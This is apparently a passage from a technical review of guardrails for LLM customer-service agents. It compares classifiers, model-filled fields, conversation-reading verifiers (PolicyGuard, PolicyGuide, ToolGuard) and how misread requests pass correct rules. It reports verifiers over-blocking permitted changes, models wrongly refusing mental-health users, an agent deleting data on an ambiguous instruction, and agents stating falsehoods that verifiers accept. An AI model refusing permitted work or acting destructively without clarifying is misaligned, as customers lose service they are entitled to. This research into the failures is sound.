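A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a list. The developer collects messages, has people mark which ones give a covered reason, and trains a small model to return a score, such as 0.83 for "covered". With enough examples, it can recognise "the doctor won't let me fly" even if no one anticipated that sentence. It takes little compute to run and, until it is retrained, normally gives the same text the same score.

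Like the old intent classifiers, it has trouble with a bare "yes" unless it also receives the question that came before. It also needs new labels whenever the airline changes what its insurance covers. And since the rule needs a yes or a no, someone has to choose a threshold for the score. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same effect. Palumbo and colleagues suggest extending their language so that rules can carry this uncertainty through to the decision, but FORGE doesn't do this yet.

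The small language models that answer SCOPE's narrow questions can do the same job without training for each question. Code can give them exactly the text they need, such as the agent's last proposal and the customer's reply.

### A field that a model fills and code tests

In the Python version of the cancellation rule, a language model chooses a reason from a list, such as `health`, `weather` or `change_of_plan`, and the code checks whether the insurance covers it. The model can use the whole conversation, so it should recognise flu as a health reason. The code guarantees that the reason comes from the list and that the rule is applied to it, but the model can still choose the wrong reason. The field also records the model's choice, so a reviewer can later compare it with what the customer wrote.

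Some systems skip this field and use only records. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a cancellation gate that checks the cabin, insurance, booking time and flight status. In one test, it blocks the cancellation of an old, uninsured basic-economy booking, and the agent refuses even when the customer demands a supervisor's override. Those fields are enough for that customer, but they can't distinguish an insured customer with flu from one who would just prefer to stay at home.

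Yu and colleagues also left the reason for a cancellation out of the 16 airline clauses they used to count violations. A language model checked a sample of the calls that passed against the full policy, and those it flagged included a cancellation for a reason that insurance doesn't cover. The low violation rates they report for their gates therefore show compliance only with those 16 clauses.

If a model does fill in the field, it matters whose words it relies on. González and Díaz (2026), in *An Auditable Symbolic–RAG–Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration*, make this a formal rule in GRACE, a system for chat on company websites. An estate agency, for example, wants to know a visitor's budget, preferred area, requirements and contact details. GRACE keeps a flag for each of these goals, which is 0 until the visitor has provided the information and 1 afterwards.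 After each message, it updates every flag as follows:

new flag = max(old flag, evidence)

"Evidence" is 1 only if something the visitor wrote meets the written criterion for that goal. Facts from the company's documents can influence the next question but never set a flag. If the agent has just quoted a price of €325,000, it may ask whether that is roughly the visitor's budget, but the price doesn't count as the budget until the visitor agrees.

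An airline could use the same rule. If the agent writes, "I'm sorry you're unwell", that sentence must not count as evidence of illness two turns later. Code can check that a quotation in the record comes from one of the customer's messages, but not whether the model's interpretation of it is correct. The user's statements also can't always be separated from the agent's, because a visitor who answers "yes" to the question about €325,000 is accepting a number that the agent supplied.

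González and Díaz tested GRACE with Mistral Small 4 on 34 scripted conversations in English and Spanish, containing 119 visitor messages. All the flags were correct after 84.9% of the messages. By the end, they were correct in 32 of the 34 conversations, because GRACE often picked up information later that it had first missed. The first figure is more relevant to a gate, since a correction two messages later may come after the booking has gone through.

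Checking that the words came from the visitor does not stop the model from attaching them to the wrong goal. In one case, a visitor wrote, "I need three bedrooms and a swimming pool", and GRACE marked the budget as known instead of the requirements.

The `max` in the update also means that a flag can never return to 0. That does little harm when the goal is to collect a sales lead. But if an airline stored a confirmation this way, the "yes" would still count after the customer wrote, "Wait, don't book it yet." González and Díaz leave withdrawn and changed preferences to future work, and their design would need to support them before it could handle consent.

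### Why a check needs the conversation

Kang and colleagues give a short mathematical argument that a check that uses only the tool call can't determine whether these conditions are met. Two conversations can end in the same booking call even though the customer said "yes" in only one of them. The check must return the same result for both, so it is wrong about one. Looking up the airline's records doesn't help if the records are the same for both.

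They also calculate how much such a check loses. Let A be the call, H the conversation and earlier tool results, and p the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. If a check estimates this probability from A alone, its lowest possible average squared error is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)].

Here E means the average and Var the variance. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full conversation. The second is the uncertainty added by not reading the conversation, and it measures how much p varies between conversations that lead to the same call. If nine out of ten identical booking calls follow a clear confirmation and one follows none, a check that sees only the call can do no better than estimate 90% every time. In this case the first term is 0 and the second is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

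The result holds however sophisticated the check is, so better code can't avoid it. But it applies to an ideal reader of the conversation, and a real model may still misread what was said.

### PolicyGuard: a verifier that reads the conversation

PolicyGuard, the system that Kang and colleagues built, puts a verifier between the agent and its tools. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a call that would change data, such as a booking. Calls that only read data go straight through.
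2. PolicyGuard holds the call and gives the verifier the call's arguments, the whole policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation with the tool results. It shortens any single message of more than 1,500 characters.
3. The verifier marks each item on the checklist as met or not met, then decides whether to pass or block the call. An unmet item doesn't force a block if the full policy doesn't require it in this case.
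4. If the call passes, it runs. If not, the agent receives one to three sentences about what is missing, for example that it still has to offer insurance and ask for confirmation.

The fourth step refers to the actual conversation, unlike a fixed error message, so the agent can usually correct the problem in one turn.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on the 50 airline tasks with three agents and four attempts per task. Each agent's verifier was the same model as the agent. The table compares PolicyGuard's pass^4 with the earlier results without a guard and with ToolGuard.

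| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard's gains come almost entirely from refusals. With it, every agent refused correctly in all four attempts at each of the 24 tasks that call for a refusal. On the 26 tasks that require a change, GPT-5.4 still completed five reliably and Gemini still completed six, while Sonnet went from 13 to 15. Gemini's success rate per attempt was 70.0% without PolicyGuard and 69.5% with it, so for Gemini, PolicyGuard only made the outcomes more consistent.

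The estimates are rough because there are only 50 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in pass^4 runs from 2 to 24 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and from 0 to 26 for Gemini. For Sonnet, Kang and colleagues ran four more attempts per task and measured average success instead, which rose by 4 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 7.5. When they pooled the three agents, the agent with PolicyGuard succeeded and the unguarded agent failed in 20 task-agent pairs, while the reverse happened in five (p = 0.003). On tasks that require a change, the counts were seven and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pooled test probably overstates the evidence somewhat, because it treats results for the same task under three agents as independent.

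Outside the airline tasks, the gains were tiny. With GPT-5.4, pass^4 rose from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecom.

The verifier also added 13 seconds to the average airline conversation with GPT-5.4 and 45 seconds with Gemini. Replacing the GPT-5.4 verifier with the mini version removed nearly all the delay, but pass^4 fell from 58% to 52%.

### What the verifier gains from the dialogue

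In another test, Kang and colleagues removed the messages between the customer and the agent from the verifier's input, leaving only the policy, the tool calls and their results. This version of the verifier had no checklist. GPT-5.4 failed all 104 attempts at tasks that require a change. With the messages restored, it succeeded in 26% of them. The policy requires a "yes" from the customer before each change, and without the messages the verifier had no evidence that the customer had given one.

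This confirms that the verifier needs the dialogue, but 26% is a low score. According to *PolicyGuide*, a later paper by the same three researchers, the unguarded agent completed 43% of the same kind of attempt, so even a verifier with the entire policy and conversation blocked many permitted changes. Adding the checklist brought success back to 44%. A checklist seems to make the verifier's judgement less erratic, but it can also make that judgement too literal.

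In one Gemini conversation, the customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." The verifier blocked the change because this wasn't the single word "yes". In another, the customer had already declined insurance, but the verifier still required a formal offer with the price and benefits. Without PolicyGuard, the agent completed both tasks on all four attempts. With it, the agent completed one task once and the other twice. A language model can make the same mistake as a keyword list, even though it can understand the sentence.

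The verifier can also approve a call by relying on a false statement from the agent. It accepted Sonnet's statement that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference, and Gemini's statement that a certain flight existed on the requested date. Both statements were wrong, but the calls did no harm because the simulated airline's own software rejected them.

### Why ToolGuard hurt two agents

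ToolGuard lowered pass^4 for Sonnet and Gemini, but FORGE's rules raised average success on the same 50 tasks. Since both systems enforce their rules with code, the difference must come from what the rules block and what the agents would have done without them.

The FORGE and ToolGuard studies each ran 600 guarded airline conversations. FORGE denied 93 calls, and ToolGuard blocked 533. Of ToolGuard's blocks, 514 were on tasks that require a change. Some of these were justified, since an agent can propose the wrong change on such a task, and some stopped repeated attempts at the same call. FORGE intervened in only 68 conversations, so most customers would never have noticed it.

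ToolGuard's errors were also consistent. With ToolGuard, Sonnet succeeded in 58.5% of single attempts, and its pass^4, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts, was 58%, so it nearly always either completed a task every time or failed it every time. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet each reliably completed five of the 26 change tasks with ToolGuard, although Sonnet had reliably completed 13 without it. Because two quite different agents reached the same limit, it probably comes from ToolGuard's checks.

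Part of the cause may be that the generated ToolGuard checks had no access to the conversation, as Kang and colleagues report. In FORGE, by contrast, a customer's "yes" can unlock a booking, though the search for that "yes" is crude. *PolicyGuide* states that ToolGuard can use conversation history, so the design may allow for it even if the tested code did not. Kang and colleagues call ToolGuard's checks "argument-only", which is a little misleading because the checks also look up the airline's records, an estimated seven to ten times per conversation on tasks that require a change.

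The other likely cause is faulty code, which the earlier tests of ToolGuard had already revealed. Kang and colleagues blame over-blocking for the losses but don't separate these two causes. The comparison with FORGE isn't controlled either, because the two studies used different agents and different simulated customers. FORGE's effect also varied by agent, slightly lowering Gemini 3.1 Pro's score but greatly improving GPT-5.2's. The results show that a guard is harmful when it blocks more good actions than bad ones, but they don't show that code is unsuitable for this policy.

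### PolicyGuide: checking the workflow before the action

PolicyGuard checks the agent only when it tries to change something. By then, the agent may have skipped a question several turns earlier. PolicyGuard also doesn't catch wrong instructions to the customer that involve no tool call. PolicyGuide, from the same researchers, checks the agent earlier.

It first has a language model turn the policy into a graph. The nodes are steps such as asking for an ID, looking up a booking, choosing between branches and authorising a change, and each has a condition that determines when it is complete. After every customer message, a verifier reads the conversation and follows each open request through the graph to the first incomplete step, then gives the agent that step as its next instruction. Ordinary code stores the position of each request, so the verifier doesn't have to work it out again on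 every turn.

PolicyGuide accepts facts and eligibility only if a tool result confirms them, but it accepts the customer's choices and consent from the customer's own messages. PolicyGuard's verifier is instructed simply to trust values from tools instead of the user's claims. That works for a booking time but not for consent, which no tool can confirm.

With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, pass^4 was as follows.

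| Tasks | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail (114) | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom (114) | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The difference in retail isn't statistically significant. The telecom result is by far the largest because telecom agents spend much of their time telling customers which phone settings to change, in a fixed order. A check on the agent's own tool calls doesn't cover those steps. By the researchers' count, 54% of the telecom requirements concern order, compared with about 5% in the airline policy.

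Another test measured whether agents followed the telecom procedure, using 40 tasks with four attempts each. With PolicyGuide, 56% of the conversations reached the right result through the required steps, compared with 18% without a guard and 13% with PolicyGuard. An agent can evidently reach the right final state while skipping steps the company cares about.

However, the telecom gain depends heavily on how well the agent performs without guardrails. The unguarded GPT-5.4 agent succeeded in only 38% of single telecom attempts. Palumbo and colleagues left telecom out of their study because the best agents on the public leaderboard pass more than 98% of its tasks. A company using one of those agents would have much less to gain from guardrails.

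The graph helps only if something outside the agent tracks it. When the researchers put the graph in the agent's own prompt and removed the verifier, pass^4 on 40 retail tasks fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. It stayed at 57.5% with the verifier and the plain policy, and was 72.5% with the verifier and the graph.

PolicyGuide is less strict than PolicyGuard about the final action. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message and gives the agent new advice, but then blocks nothing more until the customer writes again. If the agent ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call, the call goes through. This may be why GPT-5.4 and Gemini were reliable on only 22 of the 24 refusal tasks with PolicyGuide, compared with all 24 with PolicyGuard. However, they completed more changes with PolicyGuide: nine instead of five for GPT-5.4, and twelve instead of six for Gemini. PolicyGuide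 also costs around 40 cents per conversation, while PolicyGuard added about one cent on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4.

### Repeatable checks and shared misreadings

Fixed checks are useful because a developer can find an error and correct it permanently. If a keyword list lacks "flu", every insured customer with flu gets the wrong answer until a developer adds the word. A language-model verifier would probably have interpreted the first customer's message correctly. But if it rejects "Yes, I confirm" one day, a developer can only reword its instructions and test again.

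A verifier can also fail because it reads the same words as the agent. Suppose the agent asks, "Is this the booking you'd like to change?" and the customer replies, "Yes, that's the one." If the agent takes this as permission to make the change, a second call to the same model may well do the same. The gift card and missing flight examples show a related problem. In both, the agent's mistake became part of the conversation, and the verifier then relied on it.

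Kang and colleagues found some evidence that a separate verifier works better than asking the agent to check its own work. With the same policy and checklist, self-checking raised GPT-5.4's pass^4 from 46% to 50%, and the separate verifier raised it to 58%, a difference of four tasks between the two methods. Both methods used the same model. The study didn't include a verifier from a different company, which would better test whether misreadings are shared. Newer models probably misread less often than the ones in these studies, but two copies of a newer model still aren't independent.

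The two approaches can also work together. FORGE's `llm_check` function lets a Datalog rule query a language model. Palumbo and colleagues used it for a personal assistant that may tell a manager when someone is free, but not why they are busy. The rule blocked a draft that mentioned doctor's appointments, and the assistant rewrote it with only the times. The rule's logic is exact, but its result is only as reliable as the model's answer, and they acknowledge that the model could miss a violation in a cleverly worded reply.

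None of these studies tests all four methods on the same conversations, so choosing between them is partly judgement. The safest approach for the airline is probably to ask the model as narrow a question as possible. If a cancellation depends on the insurance, a model can choose the reason and quote the customer's words, and code can check that the customer actually said them. For a booking, code can store the agent's exact proposal, compare it with the tool call, and ask the model only whether the customer's latest reply accepted it. A verifier that sees the whole conversation is more useful for requirements that are hard to divide this way, such as the ban on offering compensation to customers who haven't asked for it.

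## How a misread request gets past correct rules

A customer with a business-class booking for Friday writes to an airline's agent, "I can't make Friday's flight." The customer wants to fly on Saturday instead. The interpretation layer reads the message as a cancellation and outputs `StartFlow(cancel_booking)`.

The flow collects the customer's IDs and a reason, looks up the booking and reaches its confirmation step. The approved question contains the word "cancel", but this airline lets a model rephrase the flow's replies, and the customer receives "Shall I take you off Friday's flight?" The customer hopes to move to Saturday, so this sounds like the obvious first step. The customer answers "Yes please" and the model emits `SetSlot(confirmed, true)`. The flow then calls the cancellation tool, and a gate checks the call.

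| Condition | What the gate reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has not flown any part of the trip | Flight records | Pass |
| There is a valid ground for cancelling | Cabin: business | Pass |
| The customer has confirmed | `confirmed` slot: true | Pass |

Each verdict follows from the facts the gate received. The airline cancels the trip, and the customer, who still has to travel, must buy a new ticket at the current fare for Saturday's flight.

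The confirmation question could have exposed the mistake if it had kept the word "cancel". The policy's examples of actions that need a "yes" omit cancellation, so an agent might not ask the question at all if its developer coded only those examples.

The rules check whether the policy permits an action, not whether the customer wanted it. If two customers have identical bookings, the rules can approve a cancellation for both, even if one wanted to cancel and the other wanted to move the booking to Saturday. This error is harder to find than a silent policy violation because an audit of the cancellation against the policy would find nothing wrong.

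Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in their experiments on task state, where some requests named two project steps that were both ready to run. In 32 of 111 cases, the software that matched requests to steps chose neither, and the gate let through whichever step the agent picked. The gate, they write, "decides eligibility, not intent". They also tried a stricter gate that refuses any step except the one the user asked for. With the smaller Qwen model and real tools, success rose from 88% to 96%, because the agent could no longer run extra steps on its own. The stricter gate would not have helped the Saturday passenger, because it compares the action with the model's reading of the request, and both were a cancellation.

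### Where misreadings enter

The table sorts misreadings by what the model gets wrong. The commands follow CALM's notation, and the examples come from an airline, a bank and a mental-health service.

| Misreading | Example | Resulting command | Could a rule notice? | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong task | "I can't make Friday's flight", from someone who wants Saturday | `StartFlow(cancel_booking)` | Only if the policy forbids cancelling this booking | A normal cancellation, perhaps followed by a new booking on the same route |
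| Wrong slot value | "Send fifteen dollars", heard as fifty | `SetSlot(amount, 50)` | Only if $50 exceeds a limit or the balance | A valid amount; the error may be audible only in the recording |
| Missed negation or correction | "Don't block my card yet" | `StartFlow(block_card)` | No | A "don't" in the message that the command ignores |
| Question taken as a request | "What happens if I cancel?" | `StartFlow(cancel_booking)` | No | A question followed by a change |
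| Unsupported request forced into a supported task | "Add my partner to my credit card", where no flow does this | `StartFlow(order_card)` | No, since ordering a card is a valid task | A flow that the customer abandons or restarts |
| False "yes" | "OK, but is there anything on Saturday?" | `SetSlot(confirmed, true)` | No, since the slot has the required value | A true slot beside a reply that isn't a yes |
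| Earlier turn forgotten | "Use my savings account today", six turns before a transfer | `SetSlot(from_account, current)` | Only if a slot holds the preference | A valid account; the preference appears only in the old message |
| Urgent disclosure missed | "I've found the dog a new home, so that's everything sorted", during a sleep exercise | `SetSlot(sleep_answer, ...)` instead of `HumanHandoff` | No, since the rule waits for a flag that the model never set | A completed exercise |

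A rule is most likely to catch a misread request when the agent gets a value wrong, because a developer can set limits on amounts and dates. There is much less information for a rule to check when the agent gets the task wrong. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), a user tells an agent to "request $30" and the agent proposes to send money instead. A balance check will pass if the account holds $30.

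Wrong tasks and wrong values can also look alike to an outside observer. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark of spoken customer service, found both errors among failed calls. Some agents cancelled or changed the wrong item, while others misheard a name or email address as the caller spelled it out.

Questions are risky because people often ask about an action before deciding on it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates safety tests for agents, makes this a separate risk category. An agent fails if it treats a question, a comparison, a draft or a conditional statement as an instruction, or if it ignores a later message telling it not to act.

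A false "yes" can come from a message that wasn't about consent. According to Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, models often take a user's fragmentary follow-up as confirming the model's assumption when the user meant to correct it. On the phone, the fragment may be just "mm-hm". Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Multilingual*, found that voice agents wrongly responded to such sounds, or to speech meant for someone else, in 87% to 94% of calls, depending on the language. They didn't measure how often agents took these sounds as consent, but an agent that responds to every "mm-hm" is likely to have trouble telling whether the caller is agreeing or only listening.

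Logs commonly record only the command the model chose, not the other commands that would have fitted the same words. To find a misreading, a reviewer has to compare the user's message with the command. For a voice agent, the reviewer may also need the audio, because the transcript can already contain the error.

### What the rules do with a wrong reading

The rules permitted an action that the Saturday passenger did not want. The same kind of misreading can also make a rule block a request it should allow, or prevent a rule from running at all.

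When the model misreads a request and a rule wrongly refuses it, the refusal looks correct in the logs because it fits the recorded facts. An example is a customer whose flu the model recorded as a change of plans. In the task-state experiments, a misread request could produce an instruction saying that a step was already done when the user still needed it. The agent followed the instruction and skipped the step.

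An agent can wrongly drop or refuse a request even when no explicit rule is involved. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists avoidable failures in which a user makes a conditional request and the agent drops it, although a tool could have checked the condition. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), researchers spoke to people who had sought mental-health support from language models. Many said the models had wrongly treated their intentions as risky and refused to continue, which left them feeling frustrated, insulted or watched. They wanted a chance to explain what they meant.

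The remaining outcome, in which the model misses a message that should trigger a rule, is the hardest to detect. Suppose a mental-health service has the rule "if the user may be at risk, hand over to a human". The rule is correct and its code may be too, but the code can act only when the model sets the risk flag. If the model recognises 90 out of 100 messages that disclose a risk, the code hands over only those 90. The other ten conversations contain no refused action or error that would reveal the miss. Counting how often the rule fired doesn't reveal it either, because a low count could mean that few users disclosed a risk or that the model missed those who did.

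Gates offer no protection here because there is no tool call to check. The harm comes from the agent continuing as normal. An airline customer who loses a seat will complain, but a person in crisis who is asked another question about sleep may leave without complaining.

### Unsupported requests

The best recent measurements concern requests that the agent has no task for. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 models on 762 customer utterances from Dialpad, a contact-centre company. For each utterance, the model picked from a list of 4 to 21 answers, each with a description but no worked examples. A configured intent fitted 618 of the utterances, and the right answer for the other 144 was "no intent".

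Nine of the 22 were decision models, which return one of the allowed answers with a probability instead of writing text. The other 13 were open-weight or inexpensive language models. The test therefore covers the kind of model a company would probably choose for a step that runs on every message, but not the strongest models of late 2026.

| Model | Supported requests given the right intent | Unsupported requests recognised |
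|---|---|---|
| OpenJev (decision model) | 92.2% | 27.1% |
| JEV (decision model) | 92.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 87.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-Decision-1 (decision model) | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 77.3% | 0.7% |

A company that tested only supported requests would pick one of the first two models, and its agent would then start a flow for roughly three quarters of unsupported requests.

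JEV assigned an intent to about 113 of the 144 unsupported requests and got about 49 of the supported ones wrong. Gemini-Decision-1 assigned an intent to only about 19 unsupported requests but got about 103 supported ones wrong, presumably often by answering "no intent". It made fewer errors in total, and more of them were probably refusals. Whether that is better depends on the tasks. A bank would surely prefer a refusal to an unwanted transfer, while a shop that only answers questions about opening hours might not care.

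Filtering by confidence removes most mistakes, but most of those that remain are the kind that starts a wrong flow. When Laskar and colleagues counted only the answers to which JEV gave a probability of at least 0.9, its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 97.1%. In 12 of the 14 remaining errors, JEV had assigned an intent to an unsupported request.

An earlier test, reported in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026), produced much better results. It used CLINC150, a public dataset from 2019 with 150 intents and 1,000 out-of-scope test messages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, recognised 85.6% of the out-of-scope messages without any training examples, while a classifier trained on 15,250 examples recognised 58.1%. The classifier did better on supported requests, scoring 96.0% against Haiku's 89.2%.

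Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 86% of unsupported requests, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, recognised only 29%. The prompts differed, and the older model may have seen CLINC150 during training, but the most likely explanation is that real callers ask for things close to what a company offers, such as adding a person to a card, and these requests are harder to reject than questions from a different field. If so, a high score on a public dataset is weak evidence of how well a model will recognise unsupported requests from a particular bank's callers.

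The trained classifier also does better when the task is narrow and labeled examples are plentiful. On ATIS, a much older set of flight queries, it chose the right intent for 95.9% of messages, compared with 84.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of that gap comes from odd compound labels in the dataset, where the language model often gave a sensible answer in the wrong form.

### Hints and requests that arrive in pieces

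People often state a problem and leave the listener to work out the request. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) sets out a scale of directness from "Open the window" through "Can you open the window?" and "I wish we had some fresh air" to "The air feels stuffy". "I can't make Friday's flight" belongs near the indirect end, since the speaker mentions the flight but not what should happen to it.

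In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) measured how such phrasing affects email and workplace agents. They used a language model to rewrite each request in several styles, then ran further checks to keep only the versions with the same intent. Two of the researchers labelled 120 of the rewritten requests for whether they kept the original intent, and agreed on all of them.

With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent, indirect phrasing lowered the success rate on ToolTalk, a set of 50 conversations, by 22.4 percentage points from 52.7%. On WorkBench, a set of email tasks, it lowered the rate by 10.7 points from 90.7%. Very formal requests had a similar effect. On WorkBench, they raised the share of tasks in which the agent called no tool from 0.4% to 12.2%.

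In both benchmarks the agents mostly did too little. On ToolTalk, indirect phrasing cut the share of required calls the agent made by 11 percentage points but hardly changed the rate of incorrect actions. So an agent may be more likely to express sympathy to the Saturday passenger and leave the booking alone than to cancel it. An interpretation layer that must answer every message with a command could behave differently, but the study didn't test one.

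An agent that acts on a vague request may not mention that the request could be read in more than one way. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five tasks with ambiguous verbs. One asked the agent to "clear each one up", and Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a usage history without establishing what the phrase meant. None of the models pointed out the ambiguity in any of the five tasks. Some happened to choose the harmless meaning, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". The cases are illustrations and don't provide an error rate, but they show why a safe outcome is weak evidence that the agent read the request correctly.

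Requests that unfold over several turns cause a separate problem. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one per turn. Performance fell by about 30% compared with giving the whole instruction at once. The models guessed early and didn't recover from wrong guesses. Those models are now old, so the 30% figure is a historical result.

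A harder test from September 2026 shows that the difficulty remains. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) rewrote the opening messages of airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench so that they omitted, distorted or obscured part of what the customer wanted. The simulated customer could also change their mind mid-conversation without saying so, and had limited patience for questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on 46.6% of the airline tasks and 49.9% of the retail tasks when it could not ask questions. The best questioning method reached 59.5% and 71.6%. When the customer's goal changed, no method did better than about 41% on the airline tasks.

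Zhang, Chao and colleagues built the faults on purpose, so these scores don't measure how common such faults are. To estimate that, they examined 16,596 sessions from a working agent platform. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user meant and what they had communicated. The share across all sessions could be higher or lower. Sessions with a mismatch needed more tool calls and got lower ratings.

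### Misheard words and less-represented languages

Many voice agents use one program to turn speech into text and a language model to read the text. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) traced how transcription errors affect the model's decisions in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* On 594 spoken requests, an agent with a perfect transcript made the right decision 82.3% of the time, counting both correct tool calls and correct decisions not to call a tool. With transcripts from three speech recognisers, which got 6% to 8% of the words wrong, this fell to between 71.9% and 74.9%.

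They then changed one word or phrase at a time in 210 of the requests. Accuracy fell by 25.7 points when they altered a negation, 21.9 for a number, 17.1 for a name and 12.4 for the words that signal the task. It fell by only 2.9 points when they changed a small function word, such as "the" to "a". A speech recogniser's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the agent will do the wrong thing.

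The edits made 216 correct decisions wrong. In 103 of these, the agent called the right tool with a wrong value, and in 42 it chose the wrong tool. In 17, it acted when it shouldn't have or failed to act when it should have. The agents were small models from 2024, and a current model would start from a higher score. But if "set it to 22 degrees" becomes "set it to 32 degrees", a better language model still receives a well-formed sentence with the wrong number.

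Noise affects a model's choice of task less than the details it fills in. Rodrigues and Vas played 120 synthesised requests with noise as loud as the speech, and the speech recogniser got 29% of the words wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 still picked the right intent for 92.5% of the requests, down from 98.3% without noise. *From Text to Voice* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which models often get the general form of a tool call right but its exact contents wrong.

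Newer voice agents, which process speech directly, have improved quickly. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) cites success rates on customer-service tasks of 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. Six months after those results, Ray and colleagues measured an average success rate of 75.1% across six languages for Grok's voice model on a similar set of tasks.

Results varied widely around that average. Across five voice set-ups, task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi stayed within about three points of English, but Mandarin was 8.4 points lower and Korean 14.7. Much of the loss occurred at the identity check. Agents found the caller's record in 81% to 85% of English calls, 60% to 74% of Mandarin calls and only 26% to 56% of Korean calls. Callers gave their family name first, as is usual in both languages, and agents often put it in the field for the given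 name. The rule that protects the account then worked as intended, but it locked out the owner because the name had been entered incorrectly.

Changing only the language of the conversation made little difference to text agents in *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026), which translated the τ²-bench tasks into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. The average success rate was 62% in English and 61% when only the conversation was in another language. It fell to 51% when the policy, tool descriptions and database were translated too, with Thai lowest at 45%. Some of that drop may come from translation errors, but a company that serves Thai customers still has reason to keep the policy and tools in English while conversing in Thai, and to test that arrangement before translating everything.

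Agents also behave differently outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, found that the strongest agents used more of their tool calls to read and fewer to make changes. Their most typical failure was making the wrong number of changes.

### Will better models remove the problem?

Some misread requests are the language model's error. To identify them, a developer can show the message and the conversation before it to several people who know the company's tasks. If they agree on what the customer wants and the model chose something else, the model misunderstood. If they disagree, the message itself is ambiguous. For voice agents, the developer can have some people read the transcript and others listen to the call. If only the listeners understand the request correctly, the information was lost before the language model received it.

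A system that rejects "Yes, I confirm the changes" as a confirmation has misunderstood the message, and errors like that should become rarer. But in an example from Bocklisch and colleagues, a customer types only "card" to a bank that can freeze, unfreeze or cancel one, and better comprehension wouldn't reveal which action the customer wants. CALM's command list includes `Clarify` for such cases, but the model still has to select it.

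The limit for ambiguous messages is easy to state. If a reader has to guess, and always picks the most likely intent given everything known, the guess is wrong with probability

1 − max P(intent | conversation),

where the maximum is taken over all the possible intents. If 60% of the customers who write "I can't make Friday's flight" want another date, 30% want to cancel and 10% want something else, even a perfect guesser fails 40% of them.

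Liu and colleagues use a similar argument to claim that larger models can't fix failures in long conversations. They split the probability of the right response R, given the conversation C, over the possible intents I:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C).

The first factor is how well the model carries out an intent, and the second is how likely it is to settle on that intent. Training can push the first factor towards 1. But if the customer left something out, that information isn't in C, and a larger model only gets better at guessing what an average customer would mean.

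This argument is convincing for an opening message, but less so for the experiments it is meant to explain, in which users revealed their instructions piece by piece. By the end of such a conversation, the model has the information it needs, and if it still answers according to its first guess, it has failed to use that information. The paper's own remedy is a second model that rewrites the conversation as a clear instruction, with the help of lessons from past failures. This could hardly work if the necessary facts were missing. A better model might therefore fix much of what the paper calls unfixable.

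So far, models with better scores haven't reliably interpreted reworded requests more consistently. Of the three models that Chen and colleagues compared, GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the original requests, but changes of style or dialect lowered its score significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons, versus one for Kimi K2.6. A higher score can drop more, which may explain some of the difference. The dialect versions were also deliberately extreme. But the rewritten requests still meant the same thing to human readers, so ambiguity can't be the main cause of the drops.

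Another failure belongs to neither group. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to classify it, but rarely asked what the user meant when simply given the question. Better training could change that, because the models can already detect the ambiguity. Clearer instructions also help. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), spelling out what counted as success before the agent started made it more likely to complete the same task every time.

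When a message remains ambiguous, a more consistent model can be worse for some customers. A model that varies from run to run will sometimes read "I can't make Friday's flight" as a cancellation and sometimes as a change of date. If 60% of the customers who send this message intend the most common meaning, a model that always picks that meaning will serve them correctly every time, but it will send the other 40% to the wrong flow every time they repeat the same words.

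## Asking, confirming and handing over when the reading is doubtful

A better model can't tell which of the customers who write "I can't make Friday's flight" want to cancel, but a question can. Once the agent has looked up whatever the records can settle, it has four options:

- act on the most likely reading;
- read it back and carry on unless the customer objects ("I'm cancelling Friday's flight. Where should I send the receipt?");
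- ask and wait, either for a yes or no ("Cancel the booking?") or for a choice ("Cancel it or move it?");
- hand over to a person.

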